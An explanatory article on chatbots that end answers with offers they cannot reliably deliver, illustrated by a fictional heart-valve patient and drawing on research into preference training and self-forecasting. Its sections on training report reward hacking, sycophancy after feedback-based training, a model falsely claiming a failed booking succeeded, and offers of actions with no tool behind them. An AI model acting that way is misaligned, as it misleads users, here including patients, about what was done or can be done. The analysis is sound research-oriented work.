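# Chatbots that offer outputs they cannot reliably produce

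## What it means for a chatbot to offer something it cannot deliver

Chatbots are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language, and most now run on large language models. After answering, a chatbot may offer to do something the user did not ask for, such as write a summary, make a picture or calculate a dose. Sometimes the system behind the chatbot cannot do the task at all, and sometimes it does the task too badly for the result to be useful.

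In a fictional exchange, a 68-year-old man waiting for surgery to replace his aortic valve asks a chatbot what the surgeon will do. The chatbot correctly answers that the surgeon will remove the narrowed valve and sew in a mechanical one or one made from animal tissue, and it describes the first days of recovery. It then asks whether he would like a labelled diagram of the new valve and a chart of his blood results, and he says yes.

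It matters whether the system can produce a diagram and a chart at all, and whether its diagrams would be right often enough to show a patient. These questions are largely independent.

### What the system can produce, and how well

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The company that runs the chatbot usually places a system prompt before the conversation, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. It may also connect the model to tools, which are other software such as a search engine or an image generator. The model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, and the tool returns its result to the model. Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, and some can display pictures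 while others show only text. The *deployment* is the combination of model, instructions, tools, memory and interface that the user encounters.

An output is *feasible* if the deployment has the tools and access to produce it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, the operator could have turned web search on or off, so whether a user had it was "a property of the deployment, not the model". The output offered in the closing question of the heart valve exchange may therefore be feasible in one deployment but not in another.

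| Fictional deployment | Labelled diagram | Chart of his blood results |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no files, no memory | Not feasible as a picture | Not feasible |
| The same, with an image generator | Feasible, quality unknown | Not feasible until he supplies the results |
| Image generator and charting software, and he has uploaded a laboratory report in this conversation | Feasible, quality unknown | Feasible, and good if the software reads the report correctly |
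| A hospital's own chatbot, with his record and a library of diagrams that surgeons have checked | Feasible, probably good | Feasible, probably good |

If he uploaded the report in another conversation last month, the chatbot can make the chart only if the deployment kept the report. A chatbot with only an image generator and charting software could reasonably say, "If you paste in your results, I can chart them," but offering a chart of "your blood results" implies that it already has them. In a borderline case, a text-only chatbot can arrange keyboard characters into a crude drawing of a valve, and whether that counts as a labelled diagram is a question about quality.

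Calling an output unreliable is of little use without naming the standard it must meet and how often it must meet it. An output is *reliable* if it is feasible and *p*, the share of attempts that meet the standard, is at least *t*, the share its purpose requires. Suppose a diagram of a heart valve has eight labels, the standard is that every label points to the right structure, and *t* is 95%. If each label is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole diagram is right in 0.97⁸ of attempts, or about 78%, so it is unreliable even though each label is usually right. The same generator might easily pass if the standard were only that the picture be recognisable as a heart valve.

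An *overreaching offer* is an offer of something that the deployed chatbot cannot produce at all, or cannot produce to the needed standard often enough. Users are more likely to notice the first kind of failure. If a text-only chatbot offers a labeled picture and a user accepts, no picture appears, and the user will probably notice. A chatbot with an image generator will produce a picture, but the user may not notice if two labels are in the wrong place. Adding a tool can therefore make an offer's failure harder to detect.

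The text before the offer is also a poor guide to what will follow. *Quality assessment of patient-facing urologic telesurgery content using validated tools* reviewed 38 answers about remote urological surgery from ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.5, and on average only about 3.5% of them included a visual aid. A patient who has read three good paragraphs still has no evidence of how well the chatbot can draw.

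### Offers and their neighbours

An *offer* here is a chatbot's unrequested proposal to produce something if the user agrees. Linguists use the word in a similar way. *The speech act of Offer* (Haddad, 2021) reviews their attempts to classify offers between people. Wunderlich reduced the offer to the conditional "if you want it, I shall do it". Hickey added that the speaker becomes committed once the hearer accepts. Leech used this condition to distinguish offers from promises, which bind the speaker unconditionally.

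Several other things a chatbot might have written to the man resemble an offer. Asking whether his new valve would be mechanical or tissue would have been a clarifying question, because the chatbot needed that fact for the task he had already set. "I'll send you the chart tomorrow morning" is a promise to act later. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment when nothing in the deployment can carry it out. "I've added the chart to your record", when no chart exists, is a false action claim, which is a statement that something has been done when it has not. Telling him that a mechanical valve requires no blood thinners would have been an ordinary factual error, dangerous but one his doctor could have corrected on the spot.

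Tang and colleagues count offers such as "want me to draft it?" separately from empty commitments because the chatbot does run again when the user replies, which is the main practical difference. An offer fails only after the user accepts it, so the answer that contains it may have no false sentences. A cardiologist grading the heart valve answer for accuracy could give it full marks. Only a user who said yes to the diagram would discover the problem, and the chatbot might respond with a bad picture, an apology, or a false action claim.

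An offer differs only slightly from a plain statement of ability. "I can draw diagrams" is either true or false, and adding "if you want" turns it into an offer. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* reports cases in which a model claimed abilities it lacked. Such misstatements may also be associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) lists messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its ability or sentience among the seven kinds that best predicted that a conversation would continue for a long time. However, many people in that study were very heavy users, and the correlation cannot establish causation.

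An offer differs from a request in who chose the task, and that difference may be a moral one. A user who asks for a diagram is guessing that the chatbot can draw, and the chatbot can decline. If the chatbot proposes the diagram instead, it has chosen the task itself, when it could have proposed something else or nothing at all. A hard or badly phrased request can't excuse a failure in that case, because the user didn't make one.

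The offer also implies ability. Tang and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle's principle that a promise presupposes that the speaker can perform the act, and the principle extends fairly easily to offers. A user who is offered a diagram infers that one is available, and this inference causes the harm. Searle had human speakers in mind, and a language model may not commit itself to anything, but the user draws the inference whether or not the model has intentions. Haddad reports Hancher's argument that every offer is "a potentially manipulative act" because it contains a push towards acceptance, which the speaker's apparent generosity can hide.

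Some users surely take these closing lines as politeness, much like "feel free to ask anytime". That reading is more plausible for vague offers than for specific ones, such as a chart of the man's own blood results. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* also notes that people tend to overestimate what automated assistants can do.

Preference training can help explain why a chatbot makes offers it cannot keep. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people, or a model of their judgements, rate its answers, then adjust it towards the kind of answer that rates higher. This can reward the wrong things. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *EUDAIMONIA* that flattery and claims of unique understanding reliably draw positive feedback from users, so a model can learn to produce them. An attractive closing offer could plausibly earn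 a good rating in the same way, particularly if the rater never takes it up.

The other idea is calibration, the agreement between confidence and success. A well-calibrated model completes about nine in ten of the tasks to which it assigns a 90% chance of success. A closing offer such as "Would you like a diagram?" states no percentage, so it reads the same whether the chance of a correct diagram is 99% or zero.

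### How often health answers end in an offer

Nobody seems to have counted unprompted offers in health answers and then checked what the chatbot delivered. The closest direct evidence comes from Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*. In February 2025, the researchers posed as 22-year-olds and asked four chatbots 21 to 24 questions each about the HPV vaccine: ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a paid service for health consultations. They did this twice per chatbot, producing eight conversations and 168 to 192 answers. They coded whether each answer ended with a summary, a follow-up question, a further direction (usually advice to see a healthcare provider or consult an official source), or some combination.

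ChatGPT and Claude "occasionally" ended answers with a follow-up question, but the study does not give a count. No answer from DeepSeek or Docus ended with a follow-up question alone. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek most often ended with a summary plus a further direction, while Docus most often ended with a further direction.

Laily and colleagues quote two closing questions, both of which are offers. Claude asked, "Would you like more specific information about any of these side effects?", and ChatGPT proposed to go deeper into particular studies or concerns. Any of these chatbots can produce more text, so both offers were feasible, but it is less clear whether they were reliable. The researchers found no invented sources or wrong figures, but found a few irrelevant links. One of ChatGPT's answers on vaccine safety linked to a page about feminizing hormone therapy, and Docus, when asked for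 a study of the HPV vaccine's safety, supplied one about measles vaccination. A chatbot that sometimes links to the wrong page might not deliver on an offer to look at specific studies. The researchers kept to their prepared questions and did not take up the offers, so their study cannot show whether the chatbots would have delivered. They also left pictures and other media out of their analysis, and developers have since replaced the models they tested.

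*ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* reports a higher figure, with the chatbot encouraging engagement with follow-up questions in 13 of 16 cases (81%). Several other measures in that study are out of 328 responses, so the 16 cases are probably not single answers. The chatbot was also built specifically to help people quit smoking, and the study treats follow-up questions as part of working as directed. "Follow-up question" is an awkward category because it covers clarifying questions as well as offers, and a counsellor who asks what triggers a craving isn't offering to do any work.

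The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a writer describes asking ChatGPT about heart valve replacement, in the period of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and getting a good answer with helpful images. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are, and which famous people have had it. All four offers were feasible because they only required text, and an error would matter most in the survival rates. The writer says almost every response ended with an offer like these. An undated post on OpenAI's user forum, *Continuation prompt strategy*, reports the same of "almost all responses" from early 2025 onwards, without data. A participant interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of language models in mental health, said that "every chat ends with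 a series of questions". People who find a habit irritating are more likely to write about it, so these reports show that the habit exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

Existing research instruments tend to miss offers or classify them as something else. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, coded the emotions in answers to 100 patient questions. Their codebook gives "I can help you find a nearby dermatology clinic" as an example of compassion, but it is also an offer that a chatbot without search or the user's location could not fulfil. The benchmark of Huang and colleagues has a category for "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for, but it draws on casual chat and does not test whether the chatbot can deliver what it offers. *Factors Shaping Trust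 and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a survey of caregivers, found that none of the evaluation frameworks it reviewed measures how well a chatbot supports an exchange of several turns, for example by offering to elaborate. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) concludes that no reliable independent framework yet exists for examining how consumer health chatbots behave in ordinary use. It attributes this partly to testers sending isolated factual questions, whereas real patients disclose context, push back and ask more questions.

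Counting offers across thousands of conversations by hand would be slow, so researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that labels or grades another model's answers. A judge can be more reliable for some labels than for others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a GPT-5.5 judge with human labels on 77 refusals of harmful requests. The judge and humans agreed in 96% of cases on whether the reply merely offered an alternative, but in 83% on whether it actually carried one out. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.92 and 0.61 respectively, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study covered refusals unrelated to health, but the gap is discouraging because delivery is also harder to recognise than an offer here.

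### Why medicine raises the stakes

A programmer who accepts an offer of code can run it, and bad code often fails at once, but a patient usually has no such test. Suppose the man comes back a month after his operation, with a mechanical valve and a prescription for a blood thinner, and accepts a chart of his clotting tests. These tests are usually reported as an INR, which is around 1 in people who take no blood thinner. Doctors keep many patients with a mechanical aortic valve between 2 and 3. If the chart shaded the ordinary laboratory range as normal, every result within his target range would look alarmingly high. He might skip a dose because of it, even though the numbers were accurate and the chart looked finished. Diagrams have the same weakness, and researchers are studying the accuracy of medical images from chatbots.

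Many people are in his position. Burns and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 476 of 607 respondents (78%) were willing to use ChatGPT for self-diagnosis, and a 2025 study in which 63 of 297 (21%) used chatbots to look for health information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) gives an older figure of 9.9% for recent use of ChatGPT for health questions, so estimates vary a good deal with the sample and the wording.

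The answers do little to help a lay reader check them. Laily and colleagues set a US eighth-grade reading level as the limit for a general audience, and answers from all four chatbots they tested averaged above it, from grade 10.7 for ChatGPT to 13.2 for Claude. Warnings are also inconsistent. In May 2025 tests by Burns and colleagues, Gemini stated that it was not a doctor or could not give medical advice in 58% of its answers, and ChatGPT did so in 10%. Even a consistent warning would be of limited use to someone who has just accepted a chart, because it wouldn't show which part of the chart to doubt.

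Unrequested help can also change a chatbot's legal position. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), an analysis of patient support chatbots under EU law, lists seven design questions that affect whether a health chatbot is likely to count as a medical device, and in which risk class. Two of them are whether the chatbot only responds to questions or also provides information proactively, and how directly its replies can guide treatment decisions. An unprompted offer to chart a patient's blood results is relevant to both. The model could have picked up this behavior in training, so a developer could have released it without deciding to include it.

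## How training and instructions lead chatbots to make offers

A chatbot can learn in training to end its answers with offers, or its operator can ask for them in the system prompt. Offers that the chatbot can't reliably fulfill have five likely causes. People who rate answers may prefer ones that sound eager. Graders may stop reading before anyone accepts the offer, so they don't see whether the chatbot can deliver. Developers may reward clicks or longer conversations, or instruct the chatbot to be proactive. The model may also imitate human assistants, who can usually do what they offer.

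Instructions are the only suspected cause that a comparison has linked to more offers the chatbot could not carry out, and that comparison covered only five scenarios. The evidence for the other causes comes from related behaviour, such as formulaic questions, flattery and false claims about actions. A model may also overestimate its own abilities, which would worsen the effects of all these causes.

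### When a reward favours an offer

Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same message and each answer receives a score called the reward. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows why it matters how far the grader reads. Suppose a closing offer adds *b* to the rating of the answer it ends. The user accepts the offer with probability *a*. The chatbot then succeeds with probability *p*, which is worth *V*, or fails, which costs *C*. A grader who sees only the first answer rewards any offer with *b* above 0, and *p* never enters the calculation. A grader who also sees the next turn rewards the offer only if

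*b* + *a*(*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*) > 0.

With *b* = 0.1, *a* = 0.4, *V* = 1 and *C* = 2, the left side is 1.2*p* − 0.7, so the offer is worth making when *p* is above about 0.58. Three offers to the heart valve patient would then score as follows.

| Offer | *p* | One-turn reward | Two-turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of blood results that the chatbot does not have | 0 | +0.10 | −0.70 |
| Diagram with eight labels, each right 97% of the time | 0.78 | +0.10 | +0.24 |
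| More text about recovery | 0.98 | +0.10 | +0.48 |

One-turn grading treats the three alike, and in practice it might favour the worst of them. A chart of the man's own results probably sounds more attractive than another paragraph about recovery, so *b* could be highest for the offer that can't succeed.

Two-turn grading eliminates the impossible chart but keeps the diagram, which falls well short of a 95% standard. Raising the break-even point to 95% would require a *C* of 24, meaning the penalty for a bad diagram would have to be 24 times the reward for a good one. Ordinary ratings of chatbot answers probably don't include penalties that large.

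Two-turn grading can still reward an offer that always fails. If fewer than 5% of users accept the offer, the small gain from sounding helpful outweighs the rare failures. The offer can also be rewarded if the grader mistakes failures for successes. With the numbers above, this happens when the grader notices fewer than about 42% of the failures. This is a realistic worry for medical diagrams because patients may not notice the errors.

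### Whether raters prefer answers with offers

One-turn grading encourages offers only if *b* is positive, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. A language model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared these labels with the votes. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the trait does not help predict the vote.

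Voters slightly disfavoured ending with a follow-up question, which scored −0.03. The score moves closer to zero when few pairs differ on a trait, so it could reflect a stronger dislike in a small number of pairs. The label also covers clarifying questions, which some voters may find more annoying than offers.

In the same data, however, confident statements scored +0.10, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, though these are fairly weak correlations. An offer to draw a diagram sounds confident, while "I can't draw, but I can describe it" admits a limitation. Voters may therefore favour the offer that hides what the chatbot cannot do, even if they don't favour closing questions in general.

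Training on clinicians' preferences had a clearer effect in the other direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. Other language models rated the quality of the counselling from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps, the reward kept rising, but the quality rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

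A separate language model searched the high-scoring replies for bad habits and found 20, including asking several questions at once and offering the patient menus of options. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies to new conversations had at least one of these habits, and the average reply had more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start. In one example, a patient mentions having ice cream with their wife. The trained model asks what she was like on their first date, and then whether the patient would rather talk about family or something else.

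The search was partly steered toward stacked questions and formulaic closings, because its instructions named them as typical things to look for. The fall in quality is better supported, since it appeared in ratings from three different judge models. The largest drop was on a scale for natural, unformulaic communication, from 3.29 at the best point to 2.52 at the end.

So psychologists' preferences, or at least a model's version of them, can reward menus and closing questions, even though visitors to a public voting site did not. But the counselling model mostly proposed topics and simple exercises, which any text chatbot can provide. The study is good evidence that preference training can make offers more common, but it doesn't show whether training does the same for offers the chatbot can't fulfil.

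### Grading that stops before delivery

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding one turn at a time makes models too passive, because a direct answer scores well immediately while a useful question helps only later. This argument and the illustration above can both be right, because a grader who ignores later turns can undervalue a good question and overvalue an attractive offer, depending on how each one sounds at the time.

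Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by the conversation it leads to. The reward for a reply *m* is the average of *R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*) over many possible continuations, where *h* is the conversation so far, *f* is the turns that follow and *g* is the user's goal. A language model plays the user to produce these continuations, up to a fixed number of turns. *R* is a score for success at the task, plus a judge model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Looking zero turns ahead gives one-turn grading, and looking one turn ahead gives something close to the two-turn grading in the illustration.

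On a document-writing task, models trained with this reward did better than those trained on immediate rewards, and looking further ahead generally helped. Wu and colleagues then asked 201 crowd workers to write documents with an anonymous assistant. With the new model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time.

That is a real benefit, but the experiment did not test offers the model could not fulfil. Its tasks were writing, programming and mathematics, so the model could always produce the right kind of output, though not always a good one. On hard mathematics problems, the best version of this small model raised its interactivity score from 44 to 60 out of 100, while its accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5%, which means it still failed about five problems in six.

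People who grade a single reply may be unable to predict what it will lead to. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) used simulated later turns to decide which of two replies was better. Two people ranked 160 pairs for each task. When they disagreed with the simulation, they had often called the pair a tie, perhaps because they could not anticipate how the conversation would develop.

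Training on longer conversations does not help if the grader still scores each reply separately. Baldo and colleagues repeated their counselling experiment with a simulated patient and conversations of up to four replies. The reward was the replies' average score, so a formulaic question could still raise the score of the reply that contained it. Quality again rose and then fell. This time the bad habits included a ritual closing question, such as "Anything else I can support you with?" To discourage overreaching offers, the reward has to depend on what the chatbot delivers after the user accepts, and the simulated chatbot needs the same tools as the real one. Otherwise, a simulation that includes an image generator would reward offers of pictures even if the real chatbot can only produce text.

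### Rewards for reactions, clicks and initiative

User ratings are cheaper than ratings from paid graders, and they come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on user ratings could go wrong. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

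In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the tool's output, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if it had never tried. The first of these is a false action claim, not an offer, but the setting closely matches the case in which graders mistake failure for success. These conversations lasted two turns, and the extra turn did not help because users still could not see the failure. A chatbot that had offered to make the booking would have faced the same incentive after the user said yes.

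On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

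OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's explanation does not mention closing offers, but the episode shows that a short-sighted reward changed a widely used chatbot in a way that satisfied the users who first tried it.

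Training on user feedback does not necessarily produce more offers, however. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta model partly on whether users would mark its messages with a heart. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them but scored worse on helpfulness than the version without that reward. Strong training of this kind could lead the model to repeat closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. A reward for the number of messages would presumably have encouraged the model to prolong conversations instead, including with the engagement hooks that some benchmarks now look for.

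Clicks are a more direct measure of whether people accept a suggestion. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the clickable follow-up questions that an Alibaba shopping assistant displays. They point out that a suggestion can attract clicks even when the assistant cannot answer it. Their own reward multiplies three scores, for whether the assistant can answer the suggestion, whether it is factually sound and whether it moves the conversation forward. A tempting suggestion that scores zero on the first therefore gets no reward.

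One of the results may be the closest existing measurement of overreaching offers. When GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote suggestions for 500 shopping queries, more than a third of the suggestions from each failed the answerability test. A much smaller model trained on the quality reward had a failure rate of 5.3%. A judge model decided which suggestions failed, and in a separate check of overall quality it agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. Nobody submitted the suggestions to the assistant to see whether it could answer them. A suggestion could also fail for reasons less relevant to overreaching, such as wording that no shopper would use.

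The study is weaker evidence that optimising for clicks causes the problem. Before using the quality reward, Sun and colleagues trained the small model on sets of suggestions in which users had clicked at least one, which raised the share of answerable suggestions from 62.1% to 82.3%. The risk they describe is plausible, but the offline comparison did not test it because it did not include a model trained to maximise predicted clicks. In live use, their final system increased a measure of chat activity by 6.81% and orders by 8.47% over an earlier version, which suggests that better suggestions don't have to reduce engagement.

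Developers can also reward initiative. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) describes a customer service chatbot that learns to draw information out of customers. The chatbot gains 2 points for a successful question and loses 1 for a question the customer rejects, 0.2 for an invalid question, and 2 for being passive. It also gains 1.5 points for stopping at the right moment, so the scheme does not reward endless questions. But when the passivity penalty applies, even a bad question loses fewer points than asking nothing. A similar scheme for offers would teach a chatbot to make a doubtful offer whenever silence counted as passivity.

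### Instructions to take the initiative

Instructions can change a chatbot's behaviour without further training. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, fictional shopping scenarios under two sets of instructions. In one, its role was a truthful general assistant. In the other, its role was a responsible sales representative who recommends a suitable product, answers the buyer's objection and proposes a specific next step. The model had no tools for taking orders, making bookings or arranging calls. Some requests failed because of usage limits, leaving five scenarios with answers under both sets of instructions.

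The general assistant proposed a concrete next step in two of the five scenarios. The sales representative did so in all five, which is unsurprising because its instructions asked for a next step. More importantly, the sales representative offered an action it had no tool for in four scenarios, compared with two for the general assistant. For example, it offered to ship a charging cable and to hold a venue, but a buyer who accepted would have received neither.

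The statistical test gives *p* = 0.25 for the increase in next steps. Here *p* measures how easily chance could explain the result, not the chance of success as in the illustration. The test counts only the three scenarios in which the two instructions led to different results. All three differed in the same direction, which would happen a quarter of the time if the instructions made no difference. Even if all five scenarios had differed in the same direction, *p* would have been 0.0625, so the experiment was too small to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

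Five scenarios are enough to show that a model will offer to ship goods it has no means of shipping, but too few to measure how often this happens or how much of it the instructions cause, especially as two of the general assistant's answers had the same fault. Each answer was also a single attempt by a small model. Tannenbaum labelled the answers knowing which instructions had produced them, and acknowledges that it is debatable whether some, such as "I can initiate an account", are unsupported offers. The company behind the research also has commercial ties to a sales chatbot. Still, this is the most direct evidence for any of the five causes, and someone could repeat the test cheaply with several hundred scenarios.

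Milder instructions can also make a chatbot take initiative when it doesn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested their original model with a prompt that encouraged follow-up and clarifying questions. With this prompt, the model wrote somewhat better documents, but it sometimes asked for clarification when nothing was unclear. A fixed instruction to be proactive applies to every answer, including those that need no follow-up. Some vendors instead tell their chatbots not to end answers with offers.

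Differences in deployment may explain why reports differ on how common offers are. Tannenbaum searched GPT-5.4's answers to 383 shopping prompts for a short list of phrases that signal a soft follow-up offer and found them in about 4%. TechRadar's writer, using ChatGPT in roughly the same period, saw an offer at the end of almost every response. The list of phrases surely missed some offers, and shopping prompts differ from a journalist's questions. But the same model can also behave differently under different instructions, so a count from one deployment may be a poor guide to another.

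### Copying assistants who can deliver

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually give a model examples of good answers to imitate. OpenAI says it uses a broad set of ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". People who write such responses draw on their experience of helpful service, in which people often offer to do things and can usually do them. A hospital secretary who asks, "Shall I send you a copy of your results?" has the patient's record and a printer. A model can learn to make the same offer from this example without gaining access to the record.

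Training a chatbot on another chatbot's answers creates a similar risk. A chatbot with an image generator might end an answer by offering a diagram. If a developer uses that answer to train a text-only chatbot, the text-only chatbot may learn to make an offer it cannot fulfill. Checking the answer for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the offer was feasible for the chatbot that wrote it.

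No one seems to have tested this explanation directly, though it is plausible. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same answers, after removing from one set every offer that the new deployment could not fulfil, and then count the overreaching offers each copy makes. The shopping assistant gives some reason to expect a difference, because training it on examples from the deployment in which it would work made its suggestions more answerable. Imitation may therefore help or harm, depending on whether the source of the examples had the same abilities as the chatbot.

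### Why some offers are worth making

A developer could avoid overreaching offers by training a chatbot never to offer anything, but users would lose suggestions that can help them decide what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often do not know what they want until they see some possibilities. Its example is a user who wants an essay with a "unique" tone. Asking which tone the user means doesn't help, because the user has not worked it out. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be personal but restrained.

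The heart valve patient may likewise not know that a picture would help him, so he may not ask for one until the chatbot suggests it. A good offer gives him something to react to even if he couldn't answer a clarifying question.

Kim and colleagues built simulated users around this idea. Each has a tree of preferences that runs from general to specific, for example from an animal to a pet to a cat. At first the user can express only the general ones. If the chatbot asks about a more specific preference, or produces a draft that satisfies it, the user discovers that preference and can mention it from then on. The chatbot earns one point for each discovery and loses up to one point for excessive length.

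Models trained this way uncovered around 10% more preferences than the best alternatives on writing and drawing tasks, and their conversations were about a third shorter. They also outperformed the CollabLLM model, which tended to ask clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. In a study with 75 crowd workers, those who wrote with the new models were more satisfied and finished sooner. This is decent evidence that suggestions can save users time, at least in creative work.

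Two assumptions in the simulation favour suggestions. A simulated user can discover only preferences that were already in the tree, so the chatbot can never talk anyone into wanting something. The user also never abandons a preference after discovering it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both points, and note that a chatbot would have more influence over a user with no initial direction. A worried patient might well accept a chart because the chatbot suggested it, without any latent wish for one.

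The reward also doesn't depend on whether the chatbot can produce what it offers. A question or suggestion earns its point as soon as it reveals a preference, before the chatbot has produced anything, so "Shall I make it a tabby cat?" could earn the point even if the model draws cats badly. Kim and colleagues do check whether the finished work satisfies the user's preferences, but as part of their evaluation, not the training reward.

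A chatbot can avoid much of this problem by writing a draft instead of offering one. If it writes two short openings for an essay, it has shown that it can, and the user can judge them immediately. This works better for a plain-language summary of an operation than for a labelled diagram, which a patient can't easily check.

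## Checking what a model knows about its own abilities

A chatbot could avoid most offers it cannot reliably fulfil if its model could predict, before each offer, whether it would succeed. Researchers have tested such predictions mainly on programming, mathematics and exam questions. On hard tasks, models usually predict success much more often than they achieve it, although most predict better than chance which tasks they will complete.

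To judge whether it can reliably produce an output, a model would have to know which tools it has in the deployment and how often it succeeds at the task with them. An operator can list the tools in the system prompt. The success rate is harder to supply because someone has to measure it, and until then the model can only estimate it.

### Noticing that a tool is missing

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when they lack the tools for a task. They ran three strong models on tasks from four existing collections, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible, and people who checked a sample of 283 agreed in more than 94% of cases. Nine models then had to judge, before starting, whether each task was feasible.

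GPT-5.5 did best but wrongly went ahead with an average of 23.5% of the impossible tasks. The small model Qwen3.5-9B went ahead with 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model, yet it went ahead with 54.6% of the impossible versions, so skill at the original tasks did not guarantee noticing when a task was impossible. These rates count only impossible tasks, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

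Models can probably tell when a task calls for a tool, which suggests that their trouble lies elsewhere. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the tools a task required. GPT-5.5 scored 98 out of 100 on tasks that depended entirely on tools. It did worse on tasks it could do unaided, such as translation. It correctly answered that it needed no tool for 68% of these, but when it did the tasks, it went without one in only 33%.

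A text-only chatbot may therefore correctly identify that a diagram requires an image generator, fail to identify that it has none, and offer the diagram anyway. Telling the model what software it is running in can help, but it can't show whether the diagram would be good.

### Scoring a forecast

To test how well a model can predict its own performance, researchers show it a task and ask for its chance of success before it makes any attempt. They have the model attempt the task in a separate conversation, and they grade the result. In many other studies, researchers ask a model how confident it is in an answer it has already written. The advance forecast is the relevant measure for offers, because a chatbot makes an offer before doing the work.

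*Overconfidence* is the mean predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model completed had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen task it failed, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

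Suppose a chatbot predicts its success at ten things it might offer the heart valve patient, then attempts them all. The numbers are invented.

| Possible offer | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary of the operation | 95% | Success |
| Questions to ask the surgeon | 90% | Success |
| Labelled diagram of the valve | 90% | Failure |
| Packing list for the hospital | 85% | Success |
| Chart of clotting tests | 80% | Failure |
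| Diagram of the incision | 80% | Failure |
| Letter to his employer | 75% | Success |
| Timetable for his medicines | 70% | Failure |
| Table of survival rates | 70% | Failure |
| Animation of the operation | 65% | Failure |

The forecasts average 80% and four of the ten attempts succeed, so the overconfidence is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points.

AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The summary had a higher forecast than all six failures, so it scores 6. The questions for the surgeon had a higher forecast than five failures and tied with the valve diagram, so they score 5.5. The packing list scores 5 and the letter scores 3. The total is 19.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.81.

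Either measure can change without the other. If the chatbot lowered every forecast by 40 points, its overconfidence would disappear but its AUROC would still be 0.81. If it forecast 40% for everything, its overconfidence would also be zero, but every pair would tie, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and its forecasts would not help it choose what to offer.

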